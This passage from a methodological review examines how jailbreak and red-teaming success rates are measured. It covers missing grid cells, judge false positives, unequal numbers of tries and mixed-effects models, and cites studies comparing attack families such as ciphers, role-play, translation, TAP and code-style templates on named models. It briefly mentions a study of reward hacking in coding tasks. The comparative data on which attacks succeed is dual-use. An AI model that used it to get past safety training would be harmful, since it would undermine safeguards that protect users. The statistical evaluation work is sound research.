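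- The judge gives no usable verdict. The results that Stanford AIMS Lab's *h4rm3l* page describes cross 113 attacks with 50 requests and six models, but leave out every response whose verdict was unclear or empty.

Even a small share of missing verdicts can remove many models from an analysis that needs complete data. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, started with 192 models and eight benchmarks. Only 169 had a response to every item, and only 134 of those had a valid score for every item.

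### When missing cells bias the result

Cells missing at random make estimates less precise but don't bias them. For example, the missing two-thirds of the cells in StrongREJECT's human-graded grid don't bias the estimates if the graders worked in random order. Gaps that depend only on the template and the request, such as those left when long templates are cut, are manageable if an additive model is roughly right. Gaps that depend on how the cell would have turned out are the serious problem.

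Suppose a template would draw harmful answers to 50 of 100 requests, and a filter blocks half of those answers but no refusals. The tester sees 25 harmful answers, 50 refusals and 25 blocked replies. If blocked replies count as failed attacks, the success rate is 25 per cent, which is correct for the model and filter together. The rate for the model alone is 50 per cent. Dropping the blocked replies gives 25 out of 75, or 33 per cent, which is wrong both for the model alone and for the model with the filter.

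More generally, let a be the share of would-be successes that stay in the data and b the share of would-be failures. Then:

observed odds of success = true odds × a/b

In the example, the true odds are 1 and a/b is 0.5, so the observed odds are 0.5, which is a probability of 33 per cent. If a/b is the same for every template, all the log-odds shift by the same amount and the ranking of templates stays correct. If a/b differs between templates, the missing data can create a template effect or hide one.

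For example, suppose 100 role-play prompts produce 40 harmful answers and 60 refusals, while 100 cipher prompts produce 20 harmful answers, 20 refusals and 60 garbled replies. If the tester drops the garbled replies, the cipher succeeds 50 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for role-play. If the tester counts them as failures, the cipher's success rate is only 20 per cent. Counting them as failures makes more sense for measuring risk, because a garbled reply is no use to an attacker.

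The choice doesn't always matter. When Chang and colleagues put incoherent replies back into their data, their main correlations barely changed. But readers can check whether it matters only if a report gives both the number of prompts sent and the number graded. Maple and colleagues define the attack success rate in the MLCommons benchmark as violating responses divided by responses evaluated, so anything that isn't evaluated is left out of both numbers. Replacing a failed attack with a different one would keep the counts equal, but the average for the original attack's template would then include results from another attack.

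If nobody knows why cells are missing, a researcher can calculate the rate twice, counting every missing cell first as a failure and then as a success. With 10 per cent of cells missing, the two rates differ by 10 percentage points, which may be small enough to settle a comparison. In the HarmBench grid, they would differ by more than 95 points. Any estimate for that full grid therefore depends on assumptions about how its makers paired templates with requests.

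### The missing benign half

Many red-teaming datasets contain only harmful requests. Crossing "harmful or benign" with "plain or templated" gives four cells, and these datasets leave both benign cells empty. Researchers can use them to test whether a template raises compliance with harmful requests, but not whether it also changes how the model treats benign ones.

Missing cells are a bigger problem when researchers use the data to test a detector, a tool that tries to recognise harmful prompts. If every prompt in a template, such as a cipher, is harmful and every plain prompt is benign, a detector can get a perfect score by recognising the template. It would then also block a harmless message in the same cipher.

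*Measuring the Wrong Thing* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) shows how large this error can be. The paper tests a score that uses a model's attention patterns to judge, before the model replies, whether a prompt is harmful. It evaluates the score by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

When Luo and colleagues encoded only the harmful prompts, their detection score reached 0.85 to 0.89. A simple measure of character entropy, calculated from the text without a language model, reached 0.997 to 1.000. That measure scored only 0.513 when neither group was encoded, so its high scores reflected the encoding and not the harm. When Luo and colleagues encoded the benign prompts as well, their score fell to between 0.50 and 0.52 for the three encodings. Four other models gave similar results.

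A second experiment filled all four cells by using 100 harmful and 100 benign requests, each in plain form and inside a template. Five types of template were divided evenly between the two groups. On a scale from 0 to 1, harmful requests scored 0.521 higher than benign ones on average. Templates lowered scores by 0.094 on average, and the interaction was −0.257.

By these figures, templates lowered the score of harmful requests by about 0.22 and raised that of benign requests by about 0.03. If Luo and colleagues had tested only harmful requests, they would have seen only the drop and could have concluded that templates lower the score of any prompt. The benign requests show that the drop was specific to harmful ones, at least for these templates and this model.

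### Leaving cells out on purpose

Leaving out cells can also be a sensible way to save money. A fractional factorial design tests a planned subset of combinations. Its main drawback is aliasing, where two effects produce exactly the same pattern in the data and can't be separated.

The role-play experiment by Chowdhury and colleagues is a good example because it tested all eight combinations of persona, scenario and suffix. Suppose they had tested only the four combinations with an odd number of these parts. The success rates below are averages for the first three models.

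| Run | Persona | Scenario | Suffix | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | No | 17.6% |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | 19.3% |
| 3 | No | No | Yes | 26.4% |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 80.2% |

Each part is present in two runs and absent from two. The persona's estimated effect is the average of runs 1 and 4 minus the average of runs 2 and 3, which is 48.9 − 22.9, or 26.1 points when calculated from the unrounded averages. But runs 1 and 4 are also the only two runs where scenario and suffix are either both present or both absent. The estimate is therefore the sum of the persona's effect and the interaction between scenario and suffix.

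In the other four combinations, which have either no parts or two, the interaction is subtracted from the persona's effect, so the estimate is 10.9 points. The full experiment gives 18.5, halfway between the two half-design estimates. The first half would make the persona look almost as important as the scenario, whose estimate is 27.8 points, while the second would make it look less than half as important.

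Larger fractions can keep each part's main effect separate from all interactions between two parts. For a template with ten parts, a standard design does this with 32 of the 1,024 versions, although some of the two-part interactions remain aliased with one another. With a planned fraction, unlike with accidental gaps, the experimenter knows in advance which effects will be mixed and can choose the subset so that the important ones stay separate.

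### Estimating a full table from part of it

*Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduces PromptEval, a method for grids of templates and test questions. It repeatedly picks a template with the fewest results so far and pairs it with one of the least-used questions not yet tried with that template. This spreads the tests evenly over both factors and avoids the imbalance behind Simpson's paradox.

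PromptEval then fits an equation for the probability of a correct answer. In its simplest form, the log-odds of success equal the template's strength minus the question's difficulty, so the model is additive, with no interaction between template and question. To estimate a template's average, PromptEval uses observed results where they exist and predictions for the remaining cells. More elaborate versions also use features of the template's text, so that results for one template can inform the estimates for similar ones.

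Maia Polo and colleagues tested the method on three ability benchmarks where the full results were known. With 200 evaluations, about 1 per cent of the table, the method could accurately estimate the median template's score. Estimating the scores of the best and worst templates usually took more data, which matters for red teaming because the strongest template is often the one of interest.

This evidence is of limited use for judging jailbreaks. The main accuracy test sorts the true and estimated scores before comparing them, so a method could do well while ranking the templates in the wrong order. A separate test of finding the best template was encouraging, but both tests used ordinary tasks. The mathematical guarantee assumes that the additive equation is correct, which is doubtful for jailbreaks because some templates may work better with particular requests.

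Later work has applied related methods to safety data, with models instead of templates as the rows of the table. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used item response theory, a family of methods from educational testing. It estimates test-takers' ability and each question's difficulty together, which puts models on a common scale even when they have answered different questions. For several benchmarks, about ten well-chosen items were enough to recover a model's full score. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) closely reproduced full rankings with at least 80 per cent fewer responses on every benchmark where that level of agreement was possible.

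Both studies treat each prompt as a single item, so their savings don't show that testers can predict the missing cells in a grid of templates and requests. Both also allow each item to have its own "discrimination", which is how sharply the chance of a safe response rises with the model's overall safety, whereas PromptEval's simplest equation gives every question the same discrimination. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested that restriction and rejected it on all eight benchmarks, with discrimination varying about tenfold within each one. If requests differ as much in how they respond to stronger templates, the simple equation will mispredict some of the empty cells. A tester could check for this by running every combination in a small part of the grid and comparing the results with the equation's predictions.

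## Can grading and counting rules create a template effect?

Grading and counting rules can make a template seem to increase attack success even if the model doesn't give harmful answers more often. This happens when the judge makes more mistakes on replies to that template, or when the tester allows one template more tries than another.

### How the judge's errors change a success rate

A judge flags some harmful responses and misses others, and it also flags some harmless ones. Its true-positive rate is the share of harmful responses it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless responses it flags. Chouldechova and colleagues show how both rates affect the result:

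expected measured rate = true-positive rate × true success rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true success rate)

Suppose a persuasion template and a cipher template both truly succeed 30 per cent of the time. The judge correctly identifies 90 per cent of the successes with either template, but its false-positive rate is 5 per cent for persuasion and 25 per cent for the cipher.

| Share of all responses | Persuasion | Cipher |
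|---|---|---|
| Harmful and flagged | 90% × 30% = 27% | 90% × 30% = 27% |
| Harmless but flagged | 5% × 70% = 3.5% | 25% × 70% = 17.5% |
| Measured success rate | 30.5% | 44.5% |

The cipher's 14-point lead comes entirely from the judge. Testing more requests would only make the estimate of this false effect more precise.

If a judge counts 90 per cent of successful attacks and 5 per cent of failed ones as successes, whichever template is used, a true gap of 20 points between two templates would be measured as 17, because the gap is multiplied by the difference between the two rates. The templates would still be ranked correctly. The judge's errors can create or reverse a template effect only if the error rates differ between templates.

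A judge that is equally accurate on two templates can still produce different success rates for them, even when the true rates are the same. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both have a true success rate of 50 per cent, and the judge correctly grades 80 per cent of each system's responses, but the measured rates are 60 and 46 per cent. Those figures imply true- and false-positive rates of 90 and 30 per cent for the first system, and 76 and 16 per cent for the second.

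### Empty jailbreaks

Many early studies counted a reply as a success if it contained no standard refusal phrase, which Souly and colleagues showed could be misleading. An earlier paper had reported that translating requests into Scots Gaelic succeeded 43 per cent of the time against GPT-4. When Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce this, the replies were mostly vacuous or incoherent. In these "empty" jailbreaks, the model didn't refuse but gave no useful help.

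"A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks" compared several automatic judges with human grades on a scale from 0 to 1. The judge that matched refusal phrases overrated responses by 0.48 on average, and its error varied by jailbreak. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, its ranking of the jailbreaks had a correlation of −0.39 with the human ranking, so it tended to rate highly the methods that people rated poorly. The correlation was 0.82 for the HarmBench judge and 0.85 and 0.90 for the two versions of the StrongREJECT judge.

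Souly and colleagues suspected that jailbreaks make a model's answers worse. They tested this by applying jailbreaks to a model whose safety training had been largely undone, and by putting ordinary multiple-choice questions into the same jailbreaks on GPT-4o. In both tests, the jailbreaks that reduced refusals the most tended to lower answer quality the most. A judge that checks only for refusals will therefore tend to overrate those jailbreak templates.

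The problem with translation remained in October 2026. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* reports that translation attacks succeeded 96.0 per cent of the time according to phrase matching, but 2.7 per cent according to a language model using the StrongREJECT criteria. They ranked first of eight attacks under phrase matching and last under the language model. On one of the three models tested, 31 of the 50 final replies just translated the request back into English.

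Judges can also disagree about fiction. In the same study, a science-fiction template succeeded in 66 per cent of cases according to phrase matching, 37 per cent according to the StrongREJECT criteria and none according to a trained classifier. Without human labels, we can't tell which figure is most accurate. Some of the disagreement may come from different definitions of success, since a story can contain some harmful detail without being much use to an attacker.

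Other features of a reply may matter too:

- **Tone.** When *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* had three models grade general answer quality, rewriting the answers in a fearful tone lowered scores by 0.4 to 2.0 points out of 10. This was not a test of harm grading, but it suggests that a persona could affect a grade through style alone.
- **Garbled output.** Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study whose judge flagged replies containing nothing but a marker for unknown text or the end of the text.
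- **Length.** They also note that measured success in HarmBench fell as models produced longer outputs, and suggest that the judge's error rates may vary with length. Templates that ask for detailed answers would then get different errors from templates that don't.

### How often are flagged successes real?

These differences persist with newer models and judges. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) sent every success flagged by its first judge to a panel of five models, and kept those that at least four rated harmful. On Opus 4.8, the panel confirmed 55 per cent of the flagged successes from a persuasion attack, but only 15.5 per cent of those from PAIR, in which a second model repeatedly rewrites the prompt. Ranking the attacks by the first judge's count would have greatly favoured PAIR.

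Precision, the share of flags that are correct, differs from the false-positive rate because it also depends on how often the attack works. If an attack almost never succeeds, most of its flagged successes will be false even if the judge rarely makes a mistake. So the panel's figures alone don't prove that the first judge had a higher false-positive rate on PAIR.

A September 2026 human audit in *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) shows how large the difference can be. Biroli sent each of 400 AdvBench requests to Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct 10,000 times, with a random disturbance to the model's input each time. Two judges graded the four million replies. Biroli then labelled 500 of them by hand without seeing the judges' verdicts, and left out 37 unclear cases.

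| | Granite Guardian | HarmBench judge |
|---|---|---|
| Share of replies flagged | 4.4% | 0.3% |
| Share of flagged replies that were harmful | 14% | 79% |
| Share caught of the harmful replies flagged by either judge | 85% | 30% |

Granite's precision of 14 per cent means that 86 per cent of the replies it flagged were harmless, not that it flagged 86 per cent of harmless replies. Reweighting Biroli's sample to the full four million gives a false-positive rate of only about 4 per cent, but there were so many harmless replies that the false alarms outnumbered the real successes.

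The HarmBench judge may have given a worse estimate of the overall rate than Granite, even though it looks much better in the table. Three of the 96 labelled replies that neither judge had flagged were harmful. If that share holds for all the unflagged replies, the true success rate was about 3.7 per cent, much closer to Granite's 4.4 than to HarmBench's 0.3, because Granite's false alarms roughly cancelled out its misses. Because this estimate depends on only three harmful replies, the true rate could be anywhere from about 2 to 9 per cent. There is no reason to expect Granite's errors to cancel out equally well for every template.

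The audit shows that error varies between requests. On the 20 hardest requests, only 2 of 97 labelled replies that Granite alone had flagged were harmful. The audit doesn't measure how error varies between templates, because it covers one small model and random disturbances.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares attacks more directly, using 6,642 human labels. A version of the StrongREJECT judge had flagged all the replies as harmful, but people judged only 1,437 of them (22 per cent) to be harmful. The study then tested four other judges on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies for each combination of attack and model. Their accuracy varied with the attack and the model, and on average was only slightly better than chance.

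That comparison makes the judges look worse than they would in normal use. It included only replies that one judge had already scored as successful attacks, rightly or wrongly, so it left out the obvious refusals. But the difficult replies are also the ones most likely to determine which attack ranks first.

### Correcting for the judge's errors

If we know both error rates, we can work backwards from the measured rate:

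true success rate = (measured rate − false-positive rate) / (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

The corrected rate is (30.5 − 5) / (90 − 5), or 30 per cent, for the persuasion template and (44.5 − 25) / (90 − 25), also 30 per cent, for the cipher, so the false effect disappears. The correction comes from a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on screening tests, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) notes. It requires a judge that does better than random guessing, which *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) states as a true-positive rate above the false-positive rate.

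Each template needs its own error rates. If we used the persuasion template's rates to correct the cipher's result, we would get 46.5 per cent, and the false gap would grow from 14 points to 16.5.

Estimating the rates requires human labels for both harmful and harmless replies under every template, including replies the judge didn't flag. *A Coin Flip for Safety* labels only flagged replies and multiplies the measured success rate by the judge's precision. This correction removes false positives but can't recover successes the judge missed.

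The human labels also add uncertainty. Suppose the judge grades 400 replies to the cipher template, and people label another 100 harmful and 100 harmless replies to estimate the judge's error rates. Correcting for those errors raises the standard error from 2.5 to about six percentage points. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) provides a confidence interval that includes this uncertainty, and a way to choose which replies to label so that the interval is shorter.

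The correction divides by the difference between the two error rates, so it becomes unstable when the judge is weak. If that difference were 20 points instead of 65, the 2.5-point standard error would grow to about 12 points, before counting uncertainty from the labels.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives a real example from biology exam questions with known answers. One model was truly 4.8 points more accurate than another. The difference between the judge's true- and false-positive rates was 0.38 for the weaker model's answers but only 0.09 for the stronger model's.

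| Method | Estimated lead of the better model | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Same error rates for both models | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Separate error rates | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |

In Fiedler's comparison of models, using the same error rates for every model made an already wrong estimate worse, and its interval still excluded zero. Using separate rates for each model avoided this false certainty, but the interval was too wide to be useful. The same algebra applies to comparisons of templates.

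PPI++, an alternative, starts from the success rate in the human-labelled sample and uses the judge's other grades to refine it. It gives those grades less weight when the judge is weak, so the estimate relies more on the human labels. In the biology example, it put the right model ahead, but by 14.9 points, with an interval that excluded the true value. When a judge is this poor, it is better to label more replies by hand or make a weaker claim.

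### One try against many

In a complete grid with one response per cell, every template gets the same number of tries. The counts become unequal when researchers treat a request as broken if any of several tries succeeds, and allow one method more tries than another.

Chouldechova and colleagues found an extreme case in a study of Llama 2 13B. One method sent each plain request eight times under each of 49 sampling settings, and a scoring model picked the best of the 392 responses. The study compared this method's 89 per cent success rate with 31 per cent for GCG, which searches for text to add to the request, but it scored GCG on a single response.

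If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in K tries is:

1 − (1 − p)^K

A request that succeeds 1 per cent of the time has about a 39 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 50 tries, and a 98 per cent chance in 392 tries. So comparing 89 with 31 per cent can't show which method is better per try.

Chouldechova and colleagues also resampled the plain requests written by Chu and colleagues. On Llama 2 7B, the success rate of these requests rose from 31 per cent with one try to 83 per cent with 50. The best jailbreak in the original study scored 88 per cent on that model, and most of the others scored below 60. The two studies' judges were not identical, and the temperature of 2.0 made this old model's replies unusually random. Still, the result shows why Chouldechova and colleagues want plain requests to get as many tries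 as the attack.

The formula applies to each request separately, not to a template's average. Suppose a role-play template always succeeds on 40 per cent of requests and never on the rest, while an encoding template succeeds 5 per cent of the time on every request.

| Tries per request | Role-play | Encoding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 40% |
| 50 | 40% | 92% |

Each ranking is correct for an attacker with that number of tries. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* reports a reversal of this kind on the model Vicuna. A rewriting attack with up to 25 responses per request beat a single response to the science-fiction template by 64 per cent to 32 per cent. When both had at most five responses, the template won by 66 per cent to 16 per cent. The rewriting attack also ran one search instead of five in the second comparison, so the number of responses may not explain the whole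 reversal.

More tries also give the judge more chances to flag a harmless response. If none of the responses is harmful and the judge has a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, it will flag at least one response for 39 per cent of requests after 50 tries. At a false-positive rate of 3 per cent, this rises to 78 per cent. If the two rates apply to different templates, a two-point difference between them with one try therefore becomes 39 points with 50. The calculation assumes independent mistakes, so the gap will be smaller if the judge keeps making the same mistakes on the same requests.

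*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* reports a test in which plain requests were each sent to Llama 2 7B 100 times. Depending on the judge, 100, 80 or 50 per cent of the requests succeeded at least once. An informal reading put the figure at about 42 per cent. A judge that seems accurate on single responses may therefore not be accurate enough to choose the best of many.

### Giving attacks equal budgets

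*Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven attacks by the number of responses they needed from the target model. The study tested 200 HarmBench requests on five models, allowed up to 100 calls per request, and counted a request as broken once the judge flagged a response.

The ranking of the methods depended on the number of calls. TAP uses a second model to develop a branching set of prompts, while Best-of-N makes random changes to the text. On Llama 3.1 8B, TAP led by 60.5 to 43.5 per cent after five calls, but Best-of-N led by 96.0 to 91.5 per cent after 100.

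Some simple templates did well despite using few calls. A set of eight code-style templates succeeded on an average of 90.7 per cent of requests across the five models, and a set of five encodings succeeded on 88.5 per cent. Six of the seven attacks that used a second model averaged between 28 and 70 per cent, even with 100 calls. However, a set of eight story templates averaged only 24 per cent.

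These figures are for whole sets of templates, and a request counted as broken if any template in the set worked. On Llama 3.1 8B, one code-style template alone succeeded on 62 per cent of requests, compared with 95.5 per cent for the full set of eight.

The advantage of the code-style templates was also limited to certain models. In a second test, with 100 other requests, a different judge and up to 20 calls, the templates succeeded on 33 per cent of requests against GPT-5, 11 per cent against Gemini 3.1 Pro and 11 per cent against Claude Sonnet 4.6. TAP succeeded on 50, 12 and 43 per cent respectively.

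Attacks that make the same number of calls to the target model can require different amounts of effort. The most successful of the eleven attacks needed about four target calls on average, but it could use a second model to rewrite the prompt up to ten times before each call. He and colleagues therefore report calls to the attacking model separately. Their measure leaves out the work of writing templates by hand, which may have taken many failed attempts.

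An equal budget doesn't remove the judge's errors either. Because each attack stopped at the first flagged response, a false positive ended the search and counted as a success. Regrading with a stricter judge could reject that response, but it wouldn't show whether the attack would have succeeded with its remaining calls. Running every attack to the full budget and saving all the responses would take more calls, but it would let other researchers recalculate the results with a different judge or fewer tries.

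## How far do the results extend beyond the templates and requests that were tested?

Suppose a tester sends 100 requests through ten role-play templates, and 30 per cent of the attacks succeed. That figure describes only those templates and requests. The conclusion "role-play succeeds about 30 per cent of the time" also covers role-play templates that nobody tested, and a different ten might have averaged 20 or 40 per cent. The margin of error for that conclusion has to reflect how much role-play templates differ from one another, which a margin calculated only from the number of responses leaves out.

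### An old error in psychology

Statisticians call a factor fixed if the researcher wants conclusions only about the levels tested, and random if those levels represent a larger set. Clark (1973), in *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, criticised psychologists for treating the words in their experiments as fixed while drawing conclusions about language in general.

Suppose a memory researcher shows each participant two kinds of words, averages each person's scores for each kind and tests the difference across participants. The test accounts for variation among people but not among words. If one of the two word lists happens to include a few very memorable words, the difference will recur when new participants see the same words, but may vanish with new words. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, suggest that many failed replications in psychology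 have this cause. Their earlier paper, *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012), shows the resulting bias in several well-known data sets.

In a crossed red-teaming dataset, both the templates and the requests are samples of this kind. Researchers have begun to apply Clark's objection to language models. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) does so in its re-evaluation of GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that generates school maths problems from templates.

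### The standard error of an average

Take a full grid with t templates, s requests and r responses per cell. If templates and requests are both random samples, the overall success rate has this variance:

variance of the mean = template variance / t + request variance / s + interaction variance / (ts) + residual variance / (tsr)

The residual is the chance variation between responses to the same prompt. Suppose the four variances for the ten role-play templates are 0.0225, 0.04, 0.0225 and 0.125. The standard deviation is then 15 percentage points for templates and 20 for requests. The variances add up to 0.21, the total variance of a yes-or-no outcome that occurs 30 per cent of the time (0.3 × 0.7).

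With t = 10, s = 100 and r = 1, the terms are 0.00225, 0.0004, 0.0000225 and 0.000125. They sum to about 0.0028, and the standard error is the square root, 5.3 points. If the tester treats the 1,000 responses as independent, the standard error is √(0.21/1,000), or 1.4 points.

Dropping terms from the formula gives the standard error for narrower claims.

| The claim covers | Standard error |
|---|---|
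| These ten templates and these 100 requests | 1.1 points |
| These ten templates, and requests of this kind | 2.3 points |
| Templates of this kind, and these 100 requests | 4.9 points |
| Templates and requests of these kinds | 5.3 points |

The figure of 1.4 points doesn't match any of these claims. It is too large for the first and too small for the rest.

With one response per cell, a tester can't separate the interaction from the residual, so they can't calculate the first row. For the same reason, *DEPART* (2026), a study of model performance across languages, leaves the highest-order interaction out of its model. The tester can still calculate the last row, because when r = 1 the formula divides both variances by the same number.

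### More templates or more requests?

The template term accounts for 80 per cent of the variance in this example, and only more templates can reduce it.

| Templates | Requests | Responses per cell | Total responses | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1 | 1,000 | 5.3 points |
| 10 | 100 | 10 | 10,000 | 5.2 points |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 4.8 points |
| 100 | 100 | 1 | 10,000 | 2.5 points |
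| 25 | 40 | 1 | 1,000 | 4.5 points |

Using ten times as many requests reduces the standard error by half a point, and even an unlimited number would leave it at 4.7. Using ten times as many templates cuts it by more than half. The last row has the same number of responses as the first but a smaller standard error than the grid with 1,000 requests. For a fixed number of responses, the best ratio of templates to requests is roughly the template variance divided by the request variance, which here gives about 24 templates and 42 requests.

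Adding requests also makes the naive calculation, which treats responses as independent, more misleading. With 100 requests, its "95 per cent" interval would contain the true average for templates of this kind about 41 per cent of the time. With 1,000 requests, that falls to about 15 per cent, because the interval shrinks much faster than the real error. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found the same pattern in data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' answers. Coverage of the naive intervals fell as the sample grew, while coverage of intervals that included the other sources of variation stayed at 95 per cent.

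The same variances would give a standard error of 2.3 points for Shen and colleagues' grid of 55 templates and 390 questions, compared with 0.14 points if all 107,250 responses were independent.

Real datasets will have different variances, and templates won't always be the largest source. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, Messing found that differences between questions made up about 80 per cent of the variance of the average, and the wording of the prompt less than 3 per cent, so adding questions was the right choice there. Attack templates probably vary much more than ordinary instructions do, because people write them to change the model's behaviour.

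There is little direct evidence on attacks. *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025) fitted a model to real red-teaming data and estimated a variance of 3.67 between prompts, in squared log-odds, and 0.43 between participants. If an average prompt succeeded half the time, a prompt one standard deviation stronger would succeed 87 per cent of the time. But the analysis has a single random effect for the whole prompt, so it can't separate variation due to the request from variation due to the wording around it. To separate them, a tester has to run a small crossed pilot and estimate the variances from that.

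The same approach works for other factors, such as the judge. In Messing's analysis of 141 responses from a safety benchmark, differences between three judges contributed 44 per cent of the variance of the average. Using three judges and three wordings of their instructions, instead of one of each, cut the projected standard error by 49 per cent at nine times the cost. A much larger design with eight repetitions cost 120 times as much and reduced the error by only another 5 per cent.

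### Comparing types of template

Researchers usually want to compare types of template, such as role-play and encoding, which takes more templates than estimating one average. If there are five templates of each type, and results for templates within a type have a standard deviation of 15 points, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 9.5 points even with unlimited requests. A true gap of 20 points would then reach statistical significance less than half the time. Detecting that gap 80 per cent of the time takes about ten templates of each type, and detecting a gap of 10 points equally often takes about 36 of each.

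Judd and colleagues show that this limit is general. When one random factor has a fixed number of levels, adding levels of the other factor usually raises the chance of detecting an effect only up to a ceiling. For a medium-sized effect and stimuli that account for 30 per cent of the variance, their formula gives a ceiling of about 20 per cent with eight stimuli and about 70 per cent with 32, no matter how many people take part.

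False positives are as serious a problem. Suppose role-play and encoding templates are equally strong on average, and a tester compares five of each on 100 requests. A test that treats all 1,000 responses as independent would report a significant difference about 56 per cent of the time, rather than the intended 5 per cent. This is consistent with Forster and Dickinson's simulations in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, where tests that ignored one source of variation had error rates at least ten times too high in extreme cases.

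### A logistic model with two random factors

The variance formula requires a balanced grid and works in percentage points. A mixed model, which combines fixed and random effects, can handle missing cells and work in log-odds. For a comparison of role-play with encoding, it could take this form:

log-odds of success = b₀ + b₁ × type + u(request) + d(request) × type + v(template) + w(request, template)

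The type is 0 for an encoding template and 1 for role-play. The terms are:

- b₀, the log-odds of success for a typical request in a typical encoding template;
- b₁, the average advantage of role-play over encoding, which is what the researcher wants to know;
- u, how much easier this request is than a typical one;
- d, how much more or less than average this request gains from role-play;
- v, how much stronger this template is than others of its type; and
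- w, the interaction between this particular request and template.

The first two are fixed effects. The model treats the other four as random draws, usually from normal distributions centred on zero, and estimates how widely each varies.

Statisticians call u and v random intercepts and d a random slope. Leaving out d means assuming that every request gains equally from role-play. If the gain varies between requests with a standard deviation of 30 points, testing 25 requests leaves a standard error of 6 points from this source alone. Adding templates can't remove this error, and a model without d omits it from the estimated uncertainty. Each template belongs to only one type, so it needs a random intercept but no random slope.

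Many published analyses include random intercepts but no random slopes. Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, tested eight models on nine coding problems under several conditions. The analysis has a fixed effect for each condition and random intercepts for model and problem, but no slopes, so it assumes that a condition shifts the log-odds equally for every model and problem. Gomez warns that nine problems are too few to estimate the variation between problems precisely.

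### Where mixed models fail

Mixed models can break down when every response in a condition is the same. In *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?*, Chen, Dawoud and colleagues (2026) tested attacks that combine text with an image, using the 313 StrongREJECT requests and five models. They fitted a logistic model with a random intercept for each request. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, attacks with visual noise in part of the image never succeeded, while attacks with unrelated photographs in place of the noise succeeded 32 per cent of the time.

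When a condition has no successes, its best-fitting effect in log-odds is infinitely negative. Software will still print a large finite number, but its size depends on where the calculation stops or on any limits built into it. Chen and colleagues therefore treated this contrast as descriptive. They found in the logs that the provider had returned an empty or rejected response to all 313 requests. The zero was therefore a result of the provider's intervention, which no statistical model could have revealed.

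In the same study, Chen and colleagues tried replacing the condition names with three measured properties of the images: the number of tiles, the amount of visual detail and how closely the image matched the request. The condition number, which rises as predictors become harder to tell apart, went from between 22 and 28 to more than 450. This happened because the properties were constant within each condition, so the 313 requests repeated the same few combinations.

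The number of templates also limits what a study can show about template features. If a researcher wants to know whether longer templates succeed more often, ten templates provide ten data points on length, whether there are 100 requests or 10,000. With four templates and three features, an equation could fit the four average success rates perfectly without providing reliable evidence about which feature matters.

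A third difficulty is estimating the template variance. If ten templates have an observed standard deviation of 15 points, the true value could plausibly be from 10 to 27. With fewer levels, the range is much wider. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, used simulated ratings from three models and estimated the variance between them at 0.077, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.020 to 4.136. Sometimes the software estimates the variance as exactly zero, and the standard error then doesn't account for differences between templates.

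### Other ways to estimate the uncertainty

Resampling avoids most of the model's assumptions. In each round, the tester draws ten templates and 100 requests from the dataset with replacement, takes the cells where they meet, and recalculates the average. The spread of these averages over thousands of rounds estimates the standard error. But each round contains only six or seven different templates on average, so the method works poorly when the dataset has few templates.

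Resampling both templates and requests is essential. Chen and colleagues resampled only the requests, and for one attack on Gemma-3-4B they reported a success rate of 60 per cent with an interval from 55 to 66. Another version of the attack, with different padding and borders, succeeded 41 per cent of the time. The interval was a reasonable guide to how the first version would do on similar requests, but not to how the attack would do if someone else built it.

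Clustered standard errors allow for correlation between responses that share a request or a template. Clustering by request alone, like resampling requests alone, misses the correlation between responses that share a template. Two-way clustering calculates the variance with responses grouped by request, adds the variance with them grouped by template, and subtracts the part counted twice. It doesn't assume normal distributions, but it needs many requests and many templates. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends a correction for small samples, citing simulations in which corrected standard errors were more accurate than bootstrapping, a form of resampling. Those simulations grouped responses in only one way, such as by the passage that several questions were about, so they don't show whether the same holds when templates and requests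 are crossed.

A Bayesian hierarchical model uses the same equation as the mixed model and adds a prior, a stated range of plausible values for each variance. The prior can prevent a template variance estimate of zero and keep the estimate for an all-zero cell finite. With ten templates, this is probably the best of the three alternatives, because the final interval reflects the uncertainty about the template variance. The result will depend noticeably on the prior, so the researcher should repeat the analysis with a wider prior and a narrower one.

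### What population do hand-picked templates represent?

All these methods treat the templates as a sample, but researchers rarely sample them. They choose templates they have read about or that seem promising, and nobody has a list of all possible role-play templates to draw from. A critic can therefore say that the template variance describes an imagined population.

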